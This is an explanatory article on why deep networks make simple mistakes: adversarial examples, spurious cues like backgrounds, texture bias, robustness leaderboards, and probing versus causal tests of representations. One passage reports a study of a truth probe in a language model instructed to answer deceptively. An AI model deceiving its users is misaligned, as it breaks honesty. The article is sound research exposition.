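# Simple failures of deep networks and whether their learned representations cause them

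## What would it mean for a representation to cause a mistake?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal, through a long series of simple calculations. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in these calculations, often many millions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs agree with the right answers on a large collection of examples. Such networks classify images, translate languages and write text. Many score very high on standard tests, but they also make mistakes that hardly any person would make. For example, an invisible change to a photograph of a panda can change the label a network gives it, and a network may label a waterbird photographed on land as a landbird.

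One hypothesis is that a network's representation, the internal code it develops for its inputs, causes these failures. Other proposed causes are the training examples, the large number of values in each input, and the final step that turns the code into an answer. Comparing these explanations requires defining some terms and being clear about what would count as evidence.

### From an image to an answer

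To a network, a photograph is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A modest image of 224 by 224 pixels makes about 150,000 of them. The first layer computes weighted sums of these numbers and passes each sum through a simple curve or threshold. The results, its activations, become the input of the second layer, and so on to the last. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as

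$$a^{(0)} = x, \qquad a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)}),$$

where $x$ is the input and $a^{(l)}$ the activations at layer $l$. The multipliers in the weighted sums are the network's weights.

The representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes it in the network. The weights compute this pattern but are not part of it, since they stay the same for every input. A network's learned representation is the general way its weights turn inputs into such patterns. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, instead use "representation" for the whole computation leading up to a single unit, while Joshi and colleagues reserve it for activations re-expressed in coordinates that make their structure easier to see.

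A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as horns or a green background. Many researchers suppose that features correspond to directions in activation space. If a layer has $d$ activations, each input gives a point $h$ in a $d$-dimensional space, and on this view the point is roughly a sum $h \approx \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction for feature $j$ and $a_j$ is the feature's strength. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, adopt this picture and cite experiments in which pushing activations along such directions changed a model's output. The picture is an approximation, and a direction may not match any concept people have a word for.

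The readout is the last part of the network, usually one linear layer, which turns the representation $h$ into an answer. It has a list of weights $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a score $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Training adjusts the weights of every layer at once, so it shapes the representation and the readout together. A loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. It repeats this step many times. Apart from mild penalties on large weights, the usual loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it does not directly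 favor any particular internal representation.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from an open-ended evolutionary search and one from gradient descent. The outputs matched, but the internal organisation differed dramatically. The network from gradient descent had what they call a fractured entangled representation, with single concepts split into disconnected pieces and unrelated concepts tied together. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence of a good representation. An error doesn't prove that the representation is bad either, because the readout can use a good representation incorrectly.

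### Measuring the mistakes

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people still give the old answer while the network gives a new one. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a maximum size $\varepsilon$, the changed input $x'$ must satisfy

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne f(x).$$

The bars stand for a measure of distance, commonly the largest change to any one number or the straight-line length. The formula leaves out the part of the definition about humans, and researchers choose $\varepsilon$ small enough to assume that part holds. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They also found that a change computed for one network can cause errors in another trained on a different subset of the data, which any explanation has to account for.

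The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in a direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever it is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly after the strongest tested change of size at most $\varepsilon$. Because this measure covers only the attacks tried, a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores image classifiers against a fixed ensemble of attacks and invites outsiders to try attacks that adapt to a particular defence.

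Adversarial training replaces the training inputs, at each step, with altered versions that raise the network's error. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues express the aim as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training against it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best network tested kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

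Other mistakes need no attacker. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but is no part of what the label means. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) puts the criterion in terms of expectation: the link is spurious if there is no reason to think it will go on holding as it did before. To detect reliance on a cue, researchers sort the test examples by cue $a$ and label $y$, so that each pair $g = (a, y)$ forms a group, as in *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025). Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the group where the network does worst:

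$$\min_{g} \; P\big(f(x) = y \mid g\big).$$

Accuracy in the worst group can be far below the average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network correctly classified every training image and 97.3% of the test images, but only 60.0% of the test images in its worst group.

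### A cow on a beach

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated the same weakness with cows. A commercial classifier labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow by the sea included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. In their main experiment, on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, the error rate rose from 19% at sites that had supplied training pictures to 41% at new sites. When each picture was cropped to the animal, the error rate still rose from 8% to 20%, so the wider scenery cannot explain the whole increase.

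*Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a thought experiment in which a network is trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most training pictures show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts, and the network reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

Suppose the representation in a toy version of that network holds two features, animal shape $s$ (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and background $b$ (+1 for green, −1 for beige). The readout computes $s + 2b$ and answers "cow" when the result is positive. A cow in a pasture scores 3 and a camel in a desert scores −3. A cow on a beach scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network answers "camel".

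The mistake may come from the training data. If no training picture shows a cow on sand, a rule about shape and a rule about green surroundings fit the examples equally well. Any learner without other knowledge could choose the wrong rule, and the remedy would be more varied pictures.

The geometry of the input space can also cause mistakes, because many tiny changes can add up across its dimensions. The photograph has 150,000 pixel values, each of which is one dimension. Suppose a repaired network gives the beach cow a score of 3, and moving any single pixel value from black to white shifts the score by 0.01. If every value then changes by 0.003, less than one of the 256 steps of brightness, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 4.5, to −1.5, and the answer changes to "camel". This account fits adversarial examples much better than it fits the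 original beach photograph, which differs greatly from a pasture photograph.

The representation itself may instead be defective, so that the readout receives incomplete or distorted information. The network may never have learned a shape feature, because greenness predicted the label so well. It may also have encoded shape and background along directions so close together that sand in the image interferes with its measure of the animal's shape. Superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, can cause this overlap.

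In the toy network, though, the shape feature is present and has the correct value for the beach cow. The network errs because its readout gives background twice the weight of shape. With the readout $3s + 0.2b$, the same activations score 2.8, and the answer is "cow".

These sources are hard to separate because training derives the representation from the data, in a space fixed by the input format, using a loss that acts through the readout. Adding a thousand pictures of cows on beaches to the training set would change both the representation and the readout, so even if the new data fixed the mistake, the representation could still have been a cause. The same mistake can also have several fixes. In the toy network, adding new pictures, deleting the background feature or replacing the readout would each be enough.

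### Changing one thing at a time

To test the representation, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the data fixed. The most direct way is to edit the activations of a trained network. Setting $b$ to zero for the beach cow raises the toy score from −1 to 1, so the background feature contributed to that error. However, we cannot tell from this edit alone whether the feature or its weight is at fault.

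Researchers can also train again on the same examples with a different objective. Sagawa and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, using a strong penalty on large weights. Accuracy in the worst group was 21.3% when they trained for low average loss and 84.6% when they trained for low loss in the worst group. The photographs were the same in both cases, so they cannot be the only cause of the mistake. But the worst-group objective also requires knowing which group each training picture belongs to, and it changes every layer, including the readout. Researchers would therefore have to examine the network's internals to learn much about the role of its representations.

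*Invariant Risk Minimization* targets the representation more explicitly. The method seeks a representation on which a single readout is optimal in several environments, such as one image collection where 80% of the cows stand in green pastures and another with a different share. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) points out that such a representation might drop the background colour. The same paper constructs a simple setting in which the method favours a predictor that generalises worse. The method also depends on a correlation that varies between training environments, an assumption that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) calls crucial.

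A more controlled experiment changes one property of the representation and little else. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed a layer in small networks so that features had to overlap, and concluded that the overlap is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. This result shows that a representation can cause the mistake, but doesn't establish whether it does in a given large network.

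The complementary experiment freezes the representation and retrains only the readout. If some new readout gets the beach cow right, along with the other animals, the representation already contained the information needed. If none does, the information is either absent or in a form that no linear layer can use, and the fault is in the earlier layers. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) refits the last layer of an ordinarily trained network on a small set in which every group is equally common, and concludes that this is enough. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the procedure on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but that the resulting network is still susceptible to spurious correlations.

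A network with random weights can help test what geometry alone produces, because neither training data nor a learned representation can explain its behaviour. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that random convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, have adversarial examples. For a given input, a single gradient step reverses the network's two-way decision with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the length of the step is of the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input as a vector and $d$ is the number of values in it. For an image with 150,000 values, that is about a quarter of one percent of the image's length, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen much, and smooth activation functions,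 which rules out the widely used ReLU.

The theorem establishes sensitivity rather than error, since a random network has no correct answer to begin with. It also does not explain the finding of Szegedy and colleagues, because two independent random networks have no obvious reason to be vulnerable to changes in the same directions. Geometry also does little to explain the unaltered beach photograph, because a network can come to associate sand with camels only through learning.

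### Why finding a feature is not enough

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for sand in the cow network. This doesn't show that the feature caused the wrong answer. The usual evidence for such a feature comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the activations. However, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the property, and later layers may never use what it detects.

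*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows that probes can decode information a network doesn't use and miss information it does use. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and computes activations for each, to count black shapes. They then copied the activations for one shape from a two-shape image into the network's run on a one-shape image. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from such patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but copying changed the answer from one to two. The experiment used synthetic images and only one model, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that information can be present in a representation without being used.

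Language models show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 model, while the model followed instructions to answer factual questions deceptively. They removed small sets of features and counted how many True/False answers flipped. Removing features that the probe relied on and the model's output was also sensitive to flipped between 13% and 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

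Labels for features can also be misleading. Bykov and colleagues found that the "Siberian husky" output of a standard image classifier also responds strongly to snowy backgrounds, which a researcher who trusted the label would miss.

We can support a causal claim by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. If some location in the network stores the sum of the first two, then replacing its activations during 1 + 2 + 3 with those from 4 + 5 + 6 should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. For the cow, the corresponding test would replace only the background activations from the beach picture with those from a pasture picture.

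Joshi and colleagues rank such claims on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, such as sand activations accompanying wrong answers. The next covers the effects of interventions, such as a lower error rate when those activations are removed. The highest covers counterfactuals, such as the claim that this particular cow would have received the right label without them. Evidence for a lower rung does not establish a higher one. Even a successful swap on the beach photograph establishes the cause of the error only for that photograph, and extending the claim to other cows on other beaches requires a model of how the network's parts work together.

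## Which elementary mistakes do accurate networks make, and do current models still make them?

Researchers have to notice a mistake before they can trace its cause. Average accuracy, the usual measure of a network's quality, doesn't help much with this because it is only the share of test examples the network gets right. If one kind of input makes up 1% of the test set, a network can get every such input wrong and lose only one percentage point.

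### How a network can score 95% and fail every exception

Take a test set of 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. Suppose 95% of them have the usual background: 475 cows stand on grass and 475 camels on sand. The exceptions are 25 cows on sand and 25 camels on grass. A network that uses only the background gets the first 950 right and the other 50 wrong, so its average accuracy is

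$$0.95 \times 100\% + 0.05 \times 0\% = 95\%.$$

Its worst-group accuracy is zero. A second network that ignores the background and recognises 94% of the animals wherever they stand would make 60 errors instead of 50, so a ranking by average accuracy would put it below the first. On a new collection in which only half of the pictures have the usual background, the first network's accuracy would drop to 50%, while the second's would stay at 94%.

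*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) points out that reducing a network's access to a predictive but spurious feature will often lower its measured accuracy, so the ranking gives developers a reason to keep the cue. The paper also cites several commercial systems that infer gender from photographs of faces, where average performance hid significantly higher error rates for women with darker skin.

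Ordinary test sets contain no adversarial examples, so a network's weakness against them does not affect its average accuracy. Researchers have to generate these inputs.

### Invisible changes to images

Image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial examples more than a decade after Szegedy and colleagues described them, although much less so than they used to be. The main public record of their robustness is the RobustBench leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, an attack may change each colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% under attack.

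In April 2026, the best network on that list had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It classifies about 94 of every 100 test images correctly, and the attacks change its answer on about 20 of those. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same list, almost 30 points lower. The leading network's developers used 300 million synthetic images in training. Its entry dates from 2024, and no later entry has surpassed it, which could reflect slow progress or a lack of new submissions.

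The figures for larger tasks come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 networks on the leaderboard with the best published results for ordinary training. ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 has 100. The table shows the network with the highest robust accuracy on each task.

| Test set | Largest change per colour value | Most robust network, ordinary accuracy | Most robust network, robust accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of any network |
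|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The attack turns about a fifth of the correct answers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet into wrong ones, and about two fifths on CIFAR-100. The rows are not directly comparable, because the attack is allowed to change each pixel value only half as much on ImageNet as on the CIFAR datasets. The ImageNet row may understate the best published robust accuracy, because *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports new ImageNet records from adversarial training with very large models and web-scale data.

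All of these scores are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*). In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 CIFAR-10 images, one network had a robust accuracy of 58% under projected gradient descent, but 52% under two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set.

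Even AutoAttack can miss weaknesses that an attack designed for a particular defence will find. One network on the RobustBench list, which has a component based on differential equations, had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% after further testing. Another defence's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The accuracy of MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's activations, fell from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10, and it lost first place as a result. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in the table also use MeanSparse, and their scores may be slightly too high because they come from AutoAttack alone. Four published defences on the list have a robust accuracy below 2%.

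The leaderboard therefore restricts which defences it accepts. According to Croce and colleagues, a defence must generally have non-zero gradients, must give the same output each time it processes the same input, and must not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make it harder for an attacker to compute a useful change to the input, without making the network much more robust.

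Robustness also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images, but the size of the drop depends on which networks are compared. The most robust ImageNet network is 12.2 points behind the best ordinary one, but much of that gap could come from their different architectures. When Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust ImageNet networks with an ordinary network of the same or nearest standard architecture, the average gap was 8.5 points, and one robust network was 0.39 points ahead. These baselines come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training.

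On CIFAR-10, a network can become robust with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The ordinary network with a robust accuracy of zero uses the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. RobustBench lists another network with the same architecture, trained adversarially with 20 million additional synthetic images, that reaches 92.44% ordinary and 67.31% robust accuracy. Compared with the ordinary network, it is 2.3 points less accurate on unaltered images and 67 points more accurate under attack, although the extra images may have helped with both. Another entry, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy.

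The loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness has also shrunk over time. In Bunzel's figures, the robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.56% ordinary accuracy, 25 points below the best network of that year. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.35%, just under 14 points below that year's best.

A network that resists these attacks can still be fragile in other ways. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across all the distortions in that test collection, which also include noise and blur. But "robust" in this literature means robust to a specified set of changes.

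Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, but add that this may only mean that changes which fool networks do not fool people. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because an attacker can compute the most damaging change from a network's weights but cannot do the same for a person's brain. The comparison is still enough for the definition used here, which only requires that people give the same answer after the change. The leaderboard covers dedicated image classifiers, so its percentages do not apply to the large models that answer questions about images in conversation.

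### Textures, hospital markers and missing greenery

Networks also make mistakes without adversarial attacks. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People nearly always named the shape, while standard networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture, calling the cat an elephant. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, so testing on them cannot distinguish a network that recognises cats by their outline from one that recognises them by their fur.

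This bias depends on the training images, not only on the architecture. When the same researchers repainted the training images in the styles of different paintings, texture no longer predicted the label, and a network of the same design trained on these images relied mostly on shape. Texture bias therefore has to be measured for each network and training set, and the 2019 result does not show how a classifier trained in 2026 would behave.

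*Shortcut learning in deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave failures of this kind a common name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. The background rule for cows and camels and the texture rule are both shortcuts. The term describes how a network performs on two kinds of test and doesn't specify whether the data, the representation or the readout is responsible.

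Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained networks on X-rays from several hospital systems. Pneumonia was much more common among the X-rays from one hospital than among those from another, so knowing the source hospital helped predict the diagnosis. A network could identify the source almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the image. Networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied training images. Testing on new patients from the original hospitals would not have revealed this shortcut, because the markers predict the diagnosis for them too.

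The researchers in these studies already suspected a particular cue. Singla and colleagues developed a method, Barlow, that searches for cues, and applied it to a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, trained on ImageNet. Barlow first passes each image through a second, adversarially trained network and records the activations just before its readout. It treats each activation as a measured property of the image. These activations are easier for people to interpret than those of an ordinary network. For each class, Barlow then picks the 20 properties that carry the most information about whether the ResNet-50 makes a mistake. Finally, it looks for a threshold on one of them that separates images the ResNet-50 often gets wrong from images it usually gets right.

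For a group of images $C$ within a class $S$, the method reports the error rate, which is the share of images in $C$ that the network gets wrong, and the error coverage, which is the share of all errors in $S$ that fall in $C$. Both are needed because a group with a very high error rate may contain only a few images. To interpret a property, people look at the images in which it is strongest, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and images that the researchers have altered to strengthen it.

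In the class "monastery", one property was greenery. The ResNet-50 misclassified 38.61% of all monastery images but 63.45% of those with little greenery. The low-greenery images account for 35.43% of the errors, which implies that they make up about 22% of the class and that the error rate on the rest is about 32%. Monastery images with little greenery are therefore about twice as likely to be misclassified as the others.

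The table gives this and some of the other cases that the researchers found for the same network.

| Class | Feature | Error rate, whole class | Error rate, feature weak | Share of the class's errors in the weak group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | Close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 45% |
| Hog | Pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78% |
| Pitcher | Handle | 34.4% | 62.5% | 55% |
| Monastery | Greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35% |
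| Baseball | Stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97% |
| Purse | Buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 64% |

Greenery is a spurious cue for monasteries, since a monastery can also stand in a desert. A pitcher's handle is part of the object, but the network depends on it so heavily that it fails when the handle is out of view. Singla and colleagues call such features overemphasised. The distinction affects the remedy. For monasteries, they suggest adding photographs with more varied backgrounds, and for purses, they suggest covering the buckle in some training images.

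A cue can also produce false positives. Of the images that the ResNet-50 labelled "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, 20.9% showed something else. Of the images given this label that had no visible dog collar, 31.8% did.

These cases are common across the thousand classes. In 59.6% of classes, a threshold on one property identified a group of images that had an error rate more than 10 percentage points above the class average and contained over a fifth of the class's errors. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also had this problem, with such a group in 97.7% of classes. It misclassified 72% of rifle images overall and 96% of those in which the trigger was not prominent. Part of the difference between 59.6% and 97.7% may be due to the method, which takes its list of properties from an adversarially trained network and may therefore describe that kind of network's errors better.

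The evidence is correlational, as Singla and colleagues acknowledge. Monastery pictures without greenery might more often show interiors, or buildings at night, which could be harder to classify for other reasons. Testing the effect of greenery itself would require adding or removing it while leaving the building unchanged. The study also used ImageNet's training images, because the training set has about 1,300 per class and the validation set only 50. The network had trained on these pictures with their correct labels, so the percentages do not estimate its error rate on new photographs.

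People can still use the method's results. Fourteen machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft examined groups of errors from the adversarially trained network, and several noticed cues they had not expected. One concluded that a feature used for seat belts was detecting hair. Another thought that the network recognised water jugs well only in professional photographs or against a clean background. They most often proposed collecting more data.

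The ResNet-50 is an old design, and newer classifiers have much higher average accuracy on ImageNet. Some of the groups in the table may well have shrunk or disappeared in these newer classifiers, but a higher average can't establish this, as the cows and camels example shows. Someone would have to repeat the search on the newer networks to find out.

### Changed numbers and simple visual questions

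Language models brought new kinds of elementary mistakes. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned word problems from a popular test of grade-school mathematics into templates, to generate many versions of each problem with different names and numbers but the same reasoning. A child who can work out the total price of 4 pencils and 3 rulers can usually do it for 6 pencils and 5 rulers. The models' accuracy varied noticeably between versions, and it fell when the numbers changed.

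The same researchers also added irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the added detail is that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell much further on these problems than on those where only the numbers were changed. The models probably learned to use every number they are given, which almost always works because nearly every number in a school problem is needed.

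Models that accept images as well as text had similar difficulties at the time. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, asked such models whether two circles overlapped, how many times two lines crossed, and which letter in a word had a ring around it. Models with high scores on much harder visual benchmarks often got these questions wrong, though people find them trivial.

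Both studies tested models from 2024, so they are not evidence that the leading models of 2026 still fail on problems with an extra kiwi or a pair of circles. A high score on harder problems does not prove that these mistakes have gone, because the 2024 models made them while scoring well on harder problems. To find out whether a current model still makes these mistakes, or mistakes in counting objects, reading a clock face and everyday common sense, researchers have to test it on questions that its training data did not contain. Later models may have trained on a problem once it is public, so a correct answer may reflect memory of the wording.

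An average score can hide the failure even on a new test. Suppose a test has 100 templates with ten versions of each, and two models each answer 90% of the questions correctly. The first model solves every version of 90 templates and no version of the other ten. It lacks some piece of mathematics, as a pupil might. The second solves nine versions of every template and fails the tenth, although all ten require the same steps. Its success depends on names and numbers that should make no difference, and only a comparison of the versions would show this.

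## Can the training data alone explain the mistakes?

The training data is a plausible cause of mistakes that involve spurious correlations. In ImageNet, bird feeders often appear with hummingbirds, and graffiti with freight cars. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus (2023) collected web photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars. Four ImageNet classifiers still labelled them "hummingbird" and "freight car", which suggests that the cause is something the networks share, such as their training pictures.

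Adversarial examples are a harder case, because people can't see anything in the training pictures that would teach a network to react to an invisible change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the pictures contain faint patterns that predict the label, even in new pictures. On their account, networks learn these patterns because doing so improves accuracy, and an attacker can reverse the patterns with a tiny change to the picture.

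### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, whether or not a network encodes it. They consider two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

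It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker makes the most damaging change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero, but does not meet the second for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

Suppose two independent measurements distinguish cats (+1) from dogs (−1). The first, a measure of shape, averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second, a faint pattern in the fur, averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. After rescaling, both have a usefulness of about 0.71. If an attacker can shift the input by up to 0.2, the usefulness of shape falls to 0.57, while that of the fur pattern falls to −0.71, so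 the pattern now indicates the wrong class as strongly as it used to indicate the right one.

If both measurements follow bell curves, a classifier that uses shape alone is right 84% of the time. The most accurate classifier also uses the fur pattern, giving it ten times as much weight per unit as shape, and is right 92% of the time. Under attack, the shape classifier's accuracy falls to 79% and the other's to 50%. Ordinary training would favour the second classifier, because the loss depends on a feature's usefulness and not on its robustness.

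Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two bell-shaped clouds of data points. The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance measure that limits the attacker and the one implied by how the data vary. For a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction.

### Rebuilding the images without fragile patterns

If this account is right, ordinary training on data without the non-robust features should produce a robust network. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to select which features to keep.

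They first trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10. For each training image $x$, they took another training image at random and changed its pixels in 1,000 small steps, until the adversarially trained network represented it in almost the same way as $x$. If $g$ is the part of the network before the readout, the new image is

$$x_r = \arg\min_{z} \|g(z) - g(x)\|_2 .$$

They gave $x_r$ the label of $x$. They had chosen the starting image without regard to that label, so whatever was left of it could not help predict the label. The useful features in the rebuilt set should therefore be mainly those that the adversarially trained network used. Finally, they trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

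The table gives its accuracy and that of three comparison networks. The attacks limit the straight-line length of the change to an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, changes up to 0.25 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.5 |
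|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network was partly robust. Images rebuilt with an ordinary network gave no such benefit, so the rebuilding procedure alone cannot explain the robustness. The results were the same when the new classifier had a different architecture from the network used to rebuild the images, so the images probably did not just encode that network's weights.

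This is good evidence that the data contribute to the vulnerability. But at the larger attack size, training on the rebuilt data gave less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved on the original images.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment tests whether non-robust features alone are enough to classify ordinary photographs. It has five steps:

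1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that always takes the next class in the list. Under the fixed rule, every picture of a cat gets the target "deer", and every picture of a deer gets the target "dog".
3. Change the image by a length of at most 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the correct label with the target.
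5. Train a new network on the changed images and their new labels, then test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Someone who learned the classes from the fixed-rule version would call cats "deer" and deer "dogs", and would get every test image wrong. The network trained on that version got 43.7% of them right, where guessing would give 10%. The network trained on the version with random targets got 63.3% right.

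Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals. Accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed rule and 87.9% with random targets. These figures are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups. If the test images have similar proportions, always answering "dog" would be right more than half the time.

The fixed-rule result is surprising because every visible property of the training images points to the wrong answer. The tiny changes must have contained information that networks use to recognize real deer and dogs. If the changes had exploited a quirk of the first network, the new network could have learned that quirk, but it would not have helped with unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that standard attacks work by reversing patterns that predict the label in real data.

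The result also suggests why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, as Szegedy and colleagues had observed. Two networks trained on different samples of the same kind of data are likely to find the same predictive patterns, so reversing a pattern fools both. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images. Adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images.

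Non-robust features do not fully explain transfer, though. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 models and found that adversarial examples made for adversarially trained networks transfer significantly better than those made for ordinary networks. Adversarially trained networks should rely less on non-robust features, so some of the transfer must have another source, perhaps robust features that most networks share.

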